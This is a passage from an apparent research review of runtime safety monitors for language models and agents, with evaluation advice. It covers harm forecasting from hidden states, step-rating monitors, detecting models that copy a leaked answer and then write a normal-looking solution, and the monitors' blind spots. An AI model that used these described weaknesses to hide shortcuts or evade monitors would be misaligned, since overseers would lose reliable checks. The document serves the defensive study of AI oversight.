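A forecast of harm at the first token doesn't mean the outcome is settled. Wang and colleagues took 25 cases in which Llama had given a harmful response and let it draw a new first token when the predicted risk was high. They found a low-risk first token in 21 cases, and 17 of the final responses were safe. They did not compare this with choosing a new first token at random, so it is unclear how much the forecast contributed.

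*AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps reading the hidden states as the model writes. At each token, it combines three scores:

$$g_t = f_t - \alpha c_t + \beta r_t$$

Here $f_t$ estimates whether harmful text will begin within the next 16 tokens, $c_t$ measures signs of a safe or supportive response, and $r_t$ measures whether the state is moving away from the prompt in a direction typical of unsafe responses. The monitor smooths the total over time and raises an alarm when it crosses a threshold. The researchers set this threshold so that at most 10% of safe responses in their calibration data would trigger an alarm.

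The monitor was tested on two sets of harmful requests, with Qwen3-8B and a small Gemma 4 model under instructions not to refuse. Depending on the model and the set of requests, 47–74% of responses triggered an alarm within 64 tokens. Stopping at the alarm would have withheld an average of 24 to 42 tokens per response. The monitor added 2.3% to the running time, compared with 79% for a separate safety model that reads the text as it appears.

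However, at least 73% of the alarms within the first 64 tokens came within the first eight, so the monitor may have been reacting mainly to the request. The test prompts have no labels for where harm begins, so we can't tell how many alarms came before that point. They also include no harmless requests, so they don't show whether the 10% limit still holds on new data.

The researchers trained the monitor mostly on openly harmful text and also tested it on subtler harm. Its AUROC was about 0.72 on unsafe conversations and 0.83–0.86 on harmful advice. These figures use the score at the end of the finished response, so they measure classification rather than early warning.

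*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that uses a separate model to rate each step of a maths solution and raises an alarm the first time a rating falls below a threshold. When it caught a wrong solution by Claude Haiku 4.5 or Mistral-7B, it did so after about half of the steps on average. More complex monitors based on e-processes caught more wrong solutions but took longer to catch them. An alarm halfway through can warn of a wrong final answer, although the mistaken step may already be in the text.

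How much the monitor caught depended heavily on the rating model. With about 30% false alarms, it caught over 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions, but only about half when it used Mistral's own token probabilities instead of a rating model. On harmful text, it caught nearly all of it when the rating model was trained on the same dataset, but less than 80% on a different dataset of conversations with a general-purpose safety model. The limit on false alarms held in these tests, but it is guaranteed only if new data resembles the calibration data.

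### Settling early because of a shortcut

When a model settles on an answer could be a warning sign if the prompt contains a shortcut. For example, a model might copy a leaked answer and then write a normal-looking solution. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, tested this with 50 school maths problems and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They gave the model each problem twice, once normally and once with a hint that stated the correct answer.

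After each full solution, they cut the reasoning every 30 tokens and forced five short answers. They recorded the first point at which at least four of the five matched the model's own final answer:

$$\tau = \min\{t/T : c(t) \ge 0.8\}$$

where $c(t)$ is the share of matching answers after $t$ tokens, and $T$ is the length of the reasoning. The median was 0.73 for normal prompts and 0.03 for prompts with a hint. This measure separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 0.878, or 0.931 on the 40 problems where the model was right both times.

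The forced answers came from the same prompt, including the hint, so the model could copy the hint. The early match shows that the answer was available, but not that the model ignored its own reasoning. On the four problems where the model gave a wrong answer despite the hint, it usually settled late, so the method would tend to miss failed attempts to use a shortcut.

A model can also settle early because the question is easy for it, as R1 did on the "New World Order" question. To treat early settling as evidence of a shortcut, we would need to know how soon the model normally settles on similar questions that have no shortcut. The method also needs the model's final answer and many extra forced answers, so it is better suited to auditing finished responses than to live monitoring. Shen and colleagues present it as a way to choose which responses to inspect more closely.

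### Agents that settle too soon

An agent that searches for information could settle on one interpretation before it has read enough. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for signs of this by running Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required it to search documents. Each step of a run consisted of a thought, an action and the result. They compared the model's hidden states at the fourth step across runs, and treated similar states as a sign that the agent had settled.

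If an agent has settled on an answer, its runs on the same question should behave alike afterward. When the runs on a question had more similar states, they also varied less in the number of steps, with a correlation of −0.35. The correlation was also negative in two other models, and it reached −0.83 on a second set of questions.

Much of the correlation between hidden states and variation may reflect what the agent had read. Runs that find the same documents are likely to have similar states and take similar actions. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted variation (−0.63) better than the hidden states did, and after controlling for it, the correlation with hidden states disappeared. That correlation was also close to zero on the harder half of the questions, where premature commitment would probably matter most.

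The agent's states were about as similar on 21 questions it nearly always got wrong, usually with the same answer, as on the questions it usually got right. Mehta and Datta conclude that their measure detects stability but cannot show whether an agent settled too soon. Showing that would require giving the agent evidence against its current interpretation and checking whether it ignores that evidence.

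With only three partial runs per question, a monitor could predict with an AUROC of 0.81 whether the agent's behaviour would be stable or variable. This figure appears to come from an easier version of the test that left out the middle 60% of questions. When told to commit to a strategy, the agent varied its behaviour 28% less than with a neutral instruction of the same length, but the agent was no more accurate.

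### Evaluating a warning monitor

These studies suggest the following steps for anyone who wants to use a commitment signal, or any other signal, as a warning.

1. Define the failure and mark where it begins, with people checking the marks. Decide how much time a useful response needs. If pausing the agent takes 50 tokens, an alarm 20 tokens before the failure is too late.

2. Set the threshold on separate data, counting at most one false alarm per response or task. Schirmer and colleagues use a simple rule for this. If $k$ of $n$ good responses trigger an alarm, they require $(k+1)/(n+1)$ to be no higher than the chosen limit. With 199 good responses and a limit of 5%, this allows nine false alarms. The limit then holds on average over possible calibration sets.

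3. Check that there is enough data. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* describes a test with only 23 good tasks for calibration, where the procedure declined to set an alarm threshold even though it had seen no false alarms. A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 10% would raise none in 23 tasks about 9% of the time.

4. Run the monitor as the model writes, and record when each first alarm comes. Report early alarms, late alarms and misses separately.

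5. Compare the results with random alarms, a rule based only on length, and a monitor that reads only the text. If the monitor combines a commitment signal with a harm classifier, test the classifier alone too. The commitment signal is worth including only if it brings more or earlier warnings at the same false-alarm rate.

6. Repeat the test on new kinds of prompts, with a realistic share of bad outputs, and report how many alarms are right.

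7. Test the response to an alarm. Choose at random whether to intervene or let the model continue, then compare the final outputs. Some flagged responses would have turned out well anyway.

8. Include the cost of stopping good responses. In the earlier example, the monitor stops 495 good outputs and 80 bad ones, or about six good outputs for each bad one. Stopping is worthwhile only if a bad output costs more than six times as much as an interrupted good one. If only 60% of the correct alarms come in time, the monitor prevents 48 bad outputs, and the ratio rises to about ten.

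A second check before stopping an output could reduce the number of good outputs stopped by mistake. Suppose it confirms 90% of the correct alarms and 10% of the false ones. The system would then stop about 72 bad outputs and 50 good ones, so 59% of the confirmed alarms would be right, but the check would reject eight correct alarms and let those bad outputs continue. The check also takes time, so the first alarm has to come earlier.
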